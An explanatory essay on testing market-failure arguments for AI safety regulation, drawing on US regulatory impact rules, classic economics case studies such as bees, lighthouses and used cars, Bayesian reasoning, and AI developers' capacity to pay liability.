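# Testing the market-failure arguments for AI safety regulation

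## Why a safety rule is expected to name a market failure

A market failure is a specific reason why voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than an achievable alternative would. Economists use the idea to judge when governments should intervene in private dealings, and officials often start from it when they write safety rules for cars, chemicals or power plants. Advocates of safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) use it too. They argue that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will spend too little money and time on preventing harm unless governments require more.

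A safety rule is expected to name the market failure it corrects because people routinely trade safety against price and convenience. Someone who buys a small car, for instance, accepts more risk in a crash than someone who buys a large one. If buyers understand a risk, bear it themselves and could pay to reduce it, a rule requiring more safety makes them pay for something they have already turned down. A regulator who wants to override that choice has to explain what went wrong with it. The explanation also helps the regulator choose a remedy. Published test results, for example, help buyers who cannot judge a product's safety but do little for bystanders the product might harm.

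### The main types of market failure

An externality is an uncompensated cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' laundry. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the cleaning, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if they did. The neighbours and the factory could settle the matter themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law made clear who had a right to clean air. Externalities persist because bargaining is expensive or rights are unclear, and both problems get worse as the number of victims grows. In the AI debate, the most important externality is third-party harm, which is harm to people other than the developer and its customers.

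A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. If one shopkeeper puts up a street lamp, it lights the pavement for the whole street, so every shopkeeper has some reason to wait for a neighbour to do it. Basic scientific research is the textbook case, because a competitor can read a published result as easily as the firm that paid for the work.

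Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something about quality or risk that the other does not. The seller of a used car, for example, knows whether the gearbox slips. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will offer only an average price, which drives owners of good cars out of the market. Sellers can often solve the problem with a warranty or an independent inspection, so a gap in knowledge does not by itself prove that the market has failed.

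The standard list also includes market power. The only pharmacy in a remote town can charge more than it could if it had a rival, and it sells less as a result.

Race dynamics is not on the standard list of market failures. It is the claim that rivalry makes each developer choose more speed and less safety than all of them would prefer together. It combines an externality with strategic interaction, where each side's result depends on what the other side does. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example from ice hockey. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, so players went bareheaded even when they would have voted for a rule requiring helmets. Once they all played without helmets, they were all at greater risk of injury, with no advantage over each other.

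The same structure fits two developers who each choose between a careful release and a fast one. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for developer A, then developer B.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developer A scores one point more by going fast than by being careful, whatever developer B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore go fast and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had been careful. Going fast raises a developer's own score by one point and lowers its rival's by two. The developer ignores the rival's loss, which is the externality.

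But the table leaves out customers and the public. A company that loses sales to a quicker rival has suffered ordinary competition, and its customers may be better off. Anyone who calls the race a market failure therefore has to show either an externality, meaning that haste harms people other than the competitors and their customers, for example by making them less safe, or that buyers cannot see the safety they are losing.

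### What a US agency has to show

Before a major rule, many governments require a regulatory impact analysis, a formal study of the need for the rule, the alternatives to it, and its benefits and costs. In the United States, President Reagan combined this analysis with White House review of agency rules, and President Clinton renewed the arrangement in Executive Order 12866, which remains in force. Stuart Shapiro, a former government regulatory analyst, recounts this history in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), conducts the review. OMB issued its instructions to agencies in 2003 in a document called Circular A-4.

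Under the Circular, an agency must first show that its action is necessary. If a statute orders the rule, the agency describes that authority and how much discretion it leaves. Otherwise the agency should identify the market failure or other social purpose behind the rule, and describe the failure in numbers as well as words where it can. OMB is especially wary of loose claims about information. Showing that buyers know less than sellers is not enough, since the market may supply enough information anyway. The agency must also document any claim that people process information badly, because the mere possibility is not enough. That documentation matters for rare and severe risks, which people are prone to overestimate or underestimate.

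Even where a market failure clearly exists, the agency should consider other remedies before turning to federal regulation, such as antitrust enforcement, product liability lawsuits, compensation schemes or action by the states. If a federal rule still looks best, the agency compares stricter and looser versions, versions that set a result and leave the method open, and versions that only require information. OMB wants agencies to compare them by net benefits, which are benefits minus costs. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to agencies' questions, OMB warns against using the ratio of benefits to costs instead. A rule that costs $1 million and brings $10 million in benefits has a far better ratio than one that costs $100 million and brings $200 million, but the second leaves society $91 million better off than the first.

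For some kinds of rule the Circular sets what it calls a "particularly demanding burden of proof". They are:

- price controls in competitive markets;
- production or sales quotas in competitive markets;
- mandatory uniform quality standards, if voluntary standards or disclosure of the hazard to buyers or users could deal with the problem adequately;
- controls on entry into employment or production, except where they are indispensable to protect health and safety or where they manage a shared resource such as a fishery.

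Two of these bear directly on AI. Prior approval, a rule under which a developer may not train or release a model until an authority permits it, is a control on entry. Its supporters would have to rely on the health and safety exception, for which the Circular's example is the testing of commercial pilots. That exception covers only controls that are "indispensable", so an agency would in practice have to show first why milder interventions, such as liability or disclosure, would fall short. A compulsory safety standard for models faces the heavier burden only if disclosure or voluntary standards would be adequate, which depends partly on the type of market failure. Disclosure may be enough when the buyer bears the risk, but an informed buyer may not care about harm to strangers.

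OMB also accepts reasons for a rule other than market failure. The Circular mentions making government work better, removing distributional unfairness, and promoting privacy and personal freedom. *Regulatory Impact Analysis* says that an agency can state a different need, and cites Executive Order 13563, under which agencies may consider values such as equity, human dignity and fairness. A rule against discriminatory hiring software or covert surveillance could rest on those grounds without any claim about how the market performs.

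None of this binds Congress or a state legislature, either of which can pass an AI safety law without an economic analysis. But the federal agency that later writes the detailed rules has to take it into account, and increasingly has to satisfy judges as well. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026), John Graham, who ran OIRA when OMB issued the 2003 text, and his former colleague Paul Noe argue that courts now expect agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless a statute forbids it. One case they cite is a 2026 decision in which a federal court in Texas threw out a merger notification rule, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had failed to consider less burdensome alternatives. Graham and Noe helped build the system they describe, and they are open about their possible bias.

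### Where the Circular stands now

In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 text with a revised Circular, announced in the Federal Register (OMB, 2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so by memorandum on February 12. As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no later one on the Circular, so the 2003 text is the current guide.

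The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 widened the accepted reasons for regulation to include biases in people's decisions. The economist Joseph Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, thought this legitimate but risky, since regulators have biases too. He wanted agencies to state separately which benefits came from correcting a traditional market failure and which from correcting a presumed mistake (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The distinction matters for AI, where a developer might cut testing because someone else will bear the harm or because it is overconfident, and the two cases look alike from outside.

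The revision also lowered the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts shrink future benefits and costs to compare them with present ones. The final 2023 version used 2 percent for most purposes, where the 2003 text uses 7 and 3 percent. A $1 billion harm thirty years from now counts as about $131 million today at 7 percent and about $552 million at 2 percent. The 2003 text also centres the analysis on US citizens and residents and has foreign effects reported separately, whereas the 2023 draft made it easier to count them. Both changes would have favoured rules against harms that are global or far in the future. Cordes still considers the older version useful.

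Other parts of the system have changed since the reinstatement. Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, which makes any new rule harder to issue, whatever its net benefits. Graham and Noe note that a separate order of February 2025 extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. In October 2025 OIRA cut its review time for deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. Shapiro thinks this may end the norm that analysis should constrain presidents of both parties. The requirement itself remains in place. *Reforming regulation*, a notice from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, for an online event planned for October 14, 2026, refers to it as part of the current process and outlines a proposal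 to end it for tax and benefit rules.

### Putting a value on a prevented death

Safety rules save lives and cost money, so comparing the two requires a common unit. The value of a statistical life is the amount that official analyses assign to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks, often from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk across many people, not the worth of a particular person's life.

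That $14.2 million is the value the US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently uses for analyses with 2025 as their base year. It has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and real incomes grew, according to DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with values updated in March 2026). At the current value, a rule that prevented ten expected deaths a year would have annual benefits of $142 million from those lives alone. Break-even analysis uses the same value to calculate how much risk a rule must remove for its benefits to equal its costs.

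Agencies apply the idea differently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to set the value for children at twice the adult value, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that the commission's approach had "no sound rationale". The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, has stopped counting the dollar value of health benefits from cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). An agency can therefore leave a whole class of deaths out of its calculation even though an official value exists.

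### How the four stories are told about AI

The broadest official statement of the case comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help prepare with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues list market failures among the challenges in managing AI risk. Their main example is an externality, in that the price of an AI product does not include its costs to society. They add that the harms are often diffuse, delayed and hard to trace, which makes it difficult to charge anyone for them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of risks described in earlier work, includes a comparison between profit-focused developers and the fossil fuel industry. The comparison shows that the argument is being made, but it does not measure how much harm developers cause without paying for it.

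Two kinds of information asymmetry are easy to confuse. In one, as with the used car, the customer cannot judge how safe a model is. In the other, which Bengio and colleagues document, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well safeguards work. *The AI risk repository* likewise describes a gap between technology companies and regulators. Regulators are not buyers, so their ignorance is not evidence that buyers are being misled. It supports a duty to disclose but weakens the case for detailed technical rules, because an official who cannot see how models are tested is poorly placed to prescribe the tests.

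The public-good argument applies to safety research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, companies have reason to invest too little in this research because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers to others. The paper also says that AI companies share a reputation, so an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the whole industry. Each company's caution therefore protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it. But the shared reputation also gives companies a motive to police one another, which makes their conduct harder to predict.

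The remaining story is about competition. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed competitive pressure to market structure. Building a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and a product gains value as more people use it. The report argued that such markets tend to discourage spending on safety. The 2026 edition adds that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety for countries as well as companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups the AI race with other coordination failures, in which everyone involved would gain from shared restraint but no one can bring it about alone.

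The 2025 edition also warns that consolidation could leave a few companies too important for governments to let fail, which might encourage those companies to take excessive risks. Too much competition and too little could therefore both lead companies to neglect safety. A costly licence could slow a race by keeping some competitors out, but it could also make the remaining companies harder to let fail. Anyone proposing one has to decide which problem is larger.

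Bengio and colleagues describe market failures but do not recommend policies or argue for any particular rule. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

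## How to turn a claimed failure into predictions that can be checked

All four stories about AI try to explain why frontier developers spend too little on preventing harm. We therefore cannot use low spending to tell which story is right, or whether any of them is. A consistency check compares a story's other implications with what people can observe. For example, if buyers cannot judge safety, trustworthy test results should change which models they buy and what they pay.

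### The procedure

A check has five steps.

1. Say whose decision the failure distorts, on which margin and against what benchmark. A margin is something a person could do a little more or less of, such as the weeks a developer spends testing a model before release. "AI is unsafe" names no decision. "Developers test for fewer weeks than they would if they paid for harm to outsiders" names the decision-maker, the margin and the benchmark. The benchmark also has to be realistic. Clifford Winston, an economist at Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that perfectly efficient markets hardly ever exist, so a failure should worry policymakers only when a market falls well short of a suitable standard.

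2. Derive implications other than the fact to be explained. If developers neglect harm because outsiders bear it, they should take more care over equally large and likely harms that fall on themselves. They should also take more care in places where courts make them pay.

3. List rival explanations and work out what each predicts. One rival is that the developer is overconfident, which calls for a different remedy, since the prospect of paying damages has little effect on a company that does not expect to cause harm. Another rival is that nothing has gone wrong, and that an extra week of testing would cost users more than it saved anyone.

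4. Choose observations on which the explanations differ. Industrial accidents in the United States fell after the government created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in the 1970s. They would have fallen if the new rules worked, but also if rising incomes led workers to demand safer jobs. The decades before the rules are more informative. Van Doren and Firey (2017), fellows of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, write that accident rates were already falling then and fell no faster afterwards. That favours the explanation from incomes, although nobody can be sure the old trend would have continued without the rules.

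5. Fix beforehand what would count against the story. Investigators should write down which result would lower their confidence, and how big a difference would matter, before they look at the data. A claim that developers "underinvest" can survive any spending figure. A claim that they cut testing time when a competitor announces a release date can fail.

The next four tests come from outside AI. In each, an economist took a textbook market failure and asked what else would have to be true if it existed.

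### Beekeepers and orchards

In 1952 the economist James Meade used apples and bees to illustrate an externality that runs in both directions. Apple blossom feeds the beekeeper's bees, and the bees pollinate the grower's blossom. Meade and others concluded that the market would supply too few apples and too few bees. *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits* (Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, 2012) explains that this conclusion rested on an assertion that growers and beekeepers do not deal with each other.

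Steven Cheung examined the assertion in a 1973 article, *The Fable of the Bees*, using 1971 data from eight beekeepers in Washington State. The assertion was wrong, because growers were paying beekeepers to bring hives to their land. But payments alone would not show that the market worked well, since the fees might have been too low to attract enough bees. So Cheung also looked at how fees varied between crops.

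A hive produces honey, which the beekeeper keeps, and pollination, which benefits the grower. Beekeepers can truck their hives to whichever crop pays best, so in a working market the pollination fee plus the value of the honey should be about the same for every crop. To use invented numbers, if a hive can earn $100 in a few weeks, the fee should be $70 for a crop that yields $30 of honey and zero for a crop that yields $100 of honey.

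Rucker and colleagues state the condition more generally. They imagine a single firm that hires land and bees and sells both the fruit and the honey. Such a firm takes both benefits into account, which makes it a good benchmark. It keeps adding hives until the last one only just pays for itself:

(price of honey × extra honey) + (price of fruit × extra fruit) = cost of one more hive

Separate growers and beekeepers reach the same number of hives if the fee covers the part of a hive's cost that the honey does not.

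Cheung found that fees were lower for crops that yielded more honey, as predicted. His evidence was thin, and some of the tests used data from only four beekeepers. Rucker and colleagues tested this again with much more data, from a survey of Pacific Northwest beekeepers that began in the late 1980s, and their results support Cheung's. Citrus growers, whose trees supply plenty of nectar but gain nothing from the bees, pay no fee. The US market for managed pollination passed $400 million in 2024, according to *Buzzing Toward Sustainability* in *Choices*.

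Neighbours are a harder case because bees can fly a mile or more, so a grower could hire few hives and rely on those next door. The economist Michael Munger, writing for Econlib, says Cheung found that growers deal with this by custom, each hiring about as many hives per acre as the neighbours do. That custom may work better among farmers who meet every season than among strangers. A market in hives also doesn't protect wild pollinators, which nobody owns or rents out.

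According to *The fable of the bees revisited* (Muth, Rucker and colleagues, 2003), economists accepted Cheung's result, but policymakers kept supporting the price of honey, partly to encourage pollination.

### Lighthouses

For more than a century, economists used the lighthouse as an example of a service that private business could not supply, because a lighthouse keeper cannot collect a fee from a passing ship. If that were true, nobody would have built lighthouses for profit. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, checked this prediction against the history of England and Wales. Between 1610 and 1675, Trinity House, the seamen's guild officially responsible for sea marks, built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. By 1820, private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses then standing.

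The lighthouse owners' agents collected tolls in port. They worked out which lights a ship had passed and charged for each one according to the ship's size. Some owners made a lot of money. After Parliament decided in 1836 to put all the lighthouses under Trinity House, Trinity House paid £445,000 for the one at Skerries alone. Coase concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of a service that only government could provide.

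Later writers objected that the government had done a lot. Each owner needed a patent from the Crown, or later an Act of Parliament, to levy the toll. Coase knew this and treated it as ordinary enforcement of property rights. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, used Coase's own method, the historical case study, to challenge his conclusion. According to Candela and Geloso's summary of that work in *The lightship in economics* (2018), the Crown set the dues and made shipowners pay them, with fines or prison if necessary. The existence of private lighthouses therefore doesn't show whether owners could charge ships unaided or only because the state compelled payment.

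To separate the two, Candela and Geloso studied the lightship at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, which two entrepreneurs established in 1731 without any official power to make ships pay. The owners took subscriptions in advance and charged ships in port by tonnage. The business was profitable until Trinity House, which claimed the sole right to charge for lights, intervened. The case shows that voluntary payment was possible on the approach to London. It is weak evidence about a remote reef, where shipowners would have had less reason to subscribe and the owner fewer chances to collect from them in port.

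None of this shows that private lighthouses were good value. Bogart, Dunn and colleagues compared them with Trinity House's in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, using figures from a parliamentary inquiry of 1834. Private lights charged an average of 0.672 pence per ton, and Trinity House charged 0.392. The private owners kept about 77 percent of their revenue after running costs, against 45 percent for Trinity House. Those margins exclude construction costs, but the private lights were old, founded in 1674 on average. Trinity House still charged 33 to 39 percent less after the researchers adjusted for location and age.

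High lighthouse prices point to market power rather than the textbook failure, an inability to charge. The patents also kept competitors from building nearby, so each owner had a local monopoly. The remedy for market power is to limit prices or end the exclusive patents, whereas an inability to charge would require public money. An investigator who asked only whether the lighthouse market had failed could have answered yes and still chosen the wrong remedy.

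Bogart and colleagues also found that dues fell between 1820 and 1834, while Parliament was pressing for reform, and changed little in the following decade. They suggest that some owners were trying to look efficient to avoid regulation. Companies that expect an AI safety rule may do the same, and their current conduct would then be a poor guide to how they would behave without the threat of regulation.

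### Used pickup trucks

The used-car example of information asymmetry comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), where a "lemon" is a car with hidden faults. Akerlof chose cars because they made the idea easy to follow and did not present them as a realistic case. *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) sets out two predictions that follow if the model applies. Traded goods should be worse than average, and goods prone to the problem should sell for less than comparable goods that are not.

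Eric Bond tested the implication about quality in 1982. Repair records for used cars were hard to find, so Bond used a 1977 Census Bureau survey of trucks to compare pickups bought used with pickups bought new. According to *Lemons in the Used Car Market*, a later study of the same question, Bond estimated how a truck's need for maintenance varied with its age, its mileage and whether it had changed hands. If owners sell their bad trucks and keep their good ones, the trucks that had changed hands should have needed more work, but Bond found no significant difference.

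This could mean that sellers knew no more than buyers. It could also mean that they knew more but warranties, inspections and dealers' reputations had solved the problem, which is closer to Bond's own reading. Either way, the prediction failed, and a rule to protect buyers of pickup trucks would have had little to correct. But maintenance records may be too crude to detect a modest difference in quality.

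Later tests gave mixed results. A 1986 study by Lacko found some sign that bad cars were driving out good ones. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) compared new-car and used-car dealers at a wholesale auction. The two groups send different shares of their trade-ins to auction, and a dealer who sends only a few may be sending the worst. If bidders suspect this, they should pay that dealer less for a car of the same model year. Genesove found only weak evidence that they did.

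Emons and Sheldon raised a rival explanation that Bond's design could not have ruled out even if the trucks had differed. Bad vehicles may change hands more often because some buyers know what they are getting and accept the risk for a low price. To show that sellers have an advantage, a study has to show that the cars on sale are worse than average and that buyers cannot tell which ones are bad. Emons and Sheldon found both in registration data from a Swiss canton.

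### Car insurance

In insurance, the buyer may know more than the seller. A driver who takes risks has more reason to buy generous cover, and an insurer that cannot tell who takes risks will lose money on them. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié turned this into a test in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000). If buyers do know more, then among drivers who look the same to the insurer, those who buy more cover should have more accidents.

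The test has to compare drivers who look the same to the insurer. Owners of fast cars may buy more cover and also crash more often, but the insurer can see the car and charge for it. In a simple comparison of all drivers, that link would look like hidden knowledge. Chiappori and Salanié therefore used the insurers' own information about each driver to predict how likely the driver was to buy more than the legal minimum of cover and how likely to cause an accident. They then checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also caused more accidents than predicted. They also sorted drivers into groups with the same characteristics and looked for a link within each group. They studied young French drivers, who have short driving records, so that differences in past experience would not distort the results.

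The study found no link between drivers' insurance cover and accidents. That counts against a serious information problem in this market, but the test has limits. A link would not have shown that risky drivers choose more cover, because having more cover may also make people drive less carefully, an effect economists call moral hazard. The lack of a link can also hide two groups that cancel out, since nervous drivers who buy a lot of insurance and drive well may offset reckless drivers who buy a lot because they expect to crash.

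### How far an observation should move the odds

Few of these results settled a question outright. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a way to say how much each should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the story is true ÷ chance of it if the rival is true)

Suppose an investigator considers two explanations for a developer's neglect of safety equally likely: outsiders bear the harm (an externality), or the developer underestimates the danger. The investigator then learns that the developer guards carefully against accidents that would damage its own computers but does little about equally likely accidents that would hurt strangers. Suppose this pattern has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the externality explanation is true and a 30 percent chance if the developer underestimates the danger. The pattern is then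 twice as likely under the externality explanation, so the odds in favor of that explanation rise from even to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent.

Suppose instead that the investigator learns that the developer's total spending on safety is low, which is 90 percent likely under either explanation. Dividing 90 by 90 gives 1, so the odds don't change. Even a certain, alarming and well-documented fact doesn't help an investigator choose between two explanations if it is equally likely under both.

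The percentages are judgements, and people will disagree about them, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree. The calculation compares only the explanations on the list. If the true explanation is missing, the odds can still move strongly towards whichever wrong one fits the evidence better.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake to make is to treat the fact that prompted an explanation as evidence for it. For example, someone notices that developers spend little on safety, proposes that this is because they don't pay for the harm they cause, and then cites the low spending as evidence. But every serious rival explanation also accounts for low spending, so that fact alone can't show which one is right.

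Another mistake is to tell the story so loosely that it fits any outcome. If a developer publishes its safety tests, a critic may call this an attempt to head off regulation, and if it keeps them private, the same critic may call it secrecy. One of those responses could be right, but publishing and not publishing cannot both be evidence for the same story, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent. If publishing is more likely under the story than under its rival, then not publishing is less likely under the story and counts against it.

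Cheung warned of a version of this error in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces. The passage says that "any government action can be justified on efficiency grounds" by someone who simply assumes that the costs of making and enforcing private deals are high enough. Defenders of markets make the same mistake in reverse if they treat every missing deal as proof that the deal was not worth making, because no observation could then show them a market failure.

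People also count related observations as if they were independent. One observation that is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false moves even odds to 2 to 1, and ten independent ones move them to 1,024 to 1. But if ten news reports all repeat one former employee's account, they provide little more evidence than one report. The same is true of several developers' safety policies if they were all copied from one template. Bogart and colleagues faced this problem when comparing the commissions that lighthouse owners paid to toll collectors. Collectors in the same port face similar conditions, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by port instead of treating each collector as independent evidence.

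### Harms that are rare or have never happened

The remaining error is to treat a lack of evidence as a refutation. How strongly a period without harm counts against a claim depends on how often the harm was supposed to occur. If someone claims that AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the claim implies a chance of only about 3 percent (0.7^10) that ten years would pass without one. After ten such years, someone who began with even odds between that claim and no risk at all should put the odds at about 35 to 1 against the claim.

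If the claimed risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent. Ten such years would lower a 50 percent probability that the claim is true to only about 47.5 percent. A 1 percent annual risk could still justify a costly rule, and settling the question by waiting would take centuries. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. AI models change quickly, so a safe decade with weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones.

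The market-failure part of the argument is easier to test than the harm itself. Whether a developer would pay for a disaster depends on its assets, its insurance and the law, all of which investigators can examine before any disaster happens. They can also study how developers handle smaller harms, but small and large harms may give a company different incentives. A developer that pays promptly for a leaked database may be unable to pay the damages a court could award after a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, which would make it "judgment-proof". Evidence from small harms would then understate the failure. But a large enough disaster would also ruin the developer's owners and endanger its staff, which gives them a reason to take care that a small harm to strangers does not.

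Even a good result of this kind can show only that developers would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe if one were possible. Whether one is possible, and how likely it is, are technical questions. Prices and contracts are evidence only of what the people who agreed to them believed about those questions.

For each of the four AI stories, the table below gives the main prediction and the rival explanation an investigator most needs to rule out. More than one story can be true at once. For example, a developer can both escape the cost of harm and underestimate it.

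| Story | Main prediction | Main rival | What the rival predicts instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers escape the cost of harm | They take less care over third-party harm than over equally large and likely harm to themselves, and more care where they have to pay for it | Developers underestimate the danger | They neglect the danger even where they would bear the cost |
| Buyers cannot judge safety | Trustworthy safety information shifts sales or prices towards safer models | Buyers can judge safety but do not want to pay for more of it | The information changes little |
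| Safety research is under-supplied | Developers spend least on research that helps their rivals as much as themselves | Skilled researchers or promising ideas are scarce | Research that developers can keep to themselves is just as scarce, and extra money produces few results |
| Competition makes developers cut safety | A developer shortens its testing when a rival catches up and lengthens it when the pressure eases | Developers would move just as fast without rivals, because they think the risk is small | Testing time does not follow rivals' progress |

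## Testing the claim that developers escape the cost of harm

Economists who study accidents have a simple model of a company that escapes part of the cost of harm. A developer chooses a care level, x, which is what it spends in money or delay on preventing harm. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident costs society H in total, of which the developer pays L. The developer picks the x that minimises

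x + p(x)L

while the best choice for everyone together minimises x + p(x)H. Either way, it makes sense to add care until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. If L is smaller than H, the developer reaches that point too early.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and its probability is $1 million divided by the amount the developer spends on care. Spending $10 million then leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident, and spending $100 million leaves a 1 percent chance.

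| Share of the harm the developer pays | Care it chooses | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | 1% | $200 million |
| 25% | $50 million | 2% | $250 million |
| 1% | $10 million | 10% | $1,010 million |

Under this formula, a developer that bears a quarter of the cost of the harm still takes half the right amount of care, and society loses fairly little. The size of L therefore matters more than the fact that it is less than H. L includes court damages, fines, lost customers and damage to the developer's own business.

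The bottom row could also describe a developer that pays for all the harm but thinks accidents are a hundredth as likely as they really are, which would spend the same $10 million. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look at how care varies. The model predicts that developers take less care over harm to third parties than over harm to customers, and more care where the law makes them pay. It also predicts less care from companies that could not pay damages and from those that lose control of their product after release.

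### Customers and outsiders

Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for it, so the developer earns less even if nobody sues. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include this effect in a model of one AI developer selling to many households. Each household will pay at most what the AI is worth to it, minus the harm it expects to suffer from using the AI. Harm from other people's use doesn't affect the price, because a household can't avoid that harm by refusing to buy.

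Developers' behavior roughly fits this pattern. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that developers try hard to stop models from inventing facts because unreliable models lose business. On catastrophic risks, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more".

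But invented facts are common and catastrophes are rare, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of who is harmed from the effect of how often the harm occurs. An overconfident developer would show the same pattern, because only frequent failures would correct its mistakes. A better test would compare harms to customers with equally large and likely harms to outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a coding agent that shuts down a customer's platform by introducing a bug. If developers guard against that much better than against an equally large and unlikely shutdown at a company that never bought their product, overconfidence is a poor explanation for the difference. The test would require figures on safety spending by type of harm, which developers rarely publish.

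Some costs to outsiders are already measurable. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Not all of that rise is a market failure, because when a large new buyer drives up a price, sellers gain what other buyers lose. A better example of an externality is the cost other customers bear when a utility builds capacity for a data centre that then uses less than planned. Ohio now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. If data centre operators forecast their needs more carefully there than in states without such a rule, the prediction about legal exposure would hold in at least one case.

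Elsewhere, the evidence on legal exposure is mixed. Trout's review of other industries finds that greater liability sometimes improves product safety little or not at all. That fits the model if customers already punish unsafe products, because the law then adds little to L. In AI, copyright owners are easy to identify and willing to sue, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims. The companies evidently take the exposure seriously, but these promises don't show that they copy less.

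### Whether developers could pay for a disaster

A judgment-proof company loses at most what it owns, so its L stops growing at that point, however large H becomes. This effect appears in studies of environmental damage. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that hazardous work had moved towards small companies with few assets, and Judson Boomhower (2019) found that an insurance requirement for oil and gas drillers improved their environmental record.

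Trout asked in 2025 which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, choosing that sum because it is about the most insurance any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $2 billion, was a possible exception because investors might rescue it. OpenAI's case was unclear because it was losing billions of dollars a year and depended on investors. Trout thought xAI more likely to survive, partly because Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to spend it on them.

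The two largest start-ups are now worth much more. The figures below combine Trout's valuations with Anthropic's price when it went public in November 2026 (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) and OpenAI's valuation when it filed to go public in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

| Company | Value in early 2025 | $20 billion as a share | Value in 2026 | $20 billion as a share |
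|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | 33% | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | 6.7% | $852 billion | 2.3% |

Anthropic could also pay in cash. Before it went public, it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, or $131 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A $20 billion judgment would take about a tenth of the total. CBS News also reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June.

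OpenAI is harder to judge. It had no debt in mid-2026, but its capital spending was only $46 million a quarter, so victims could claim few buildings or machines (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts its 2025 revenue at $13 billion against spending of $34 billion. OpenAI therefore needs investors to keep funding it, and a disaster might scare them off.

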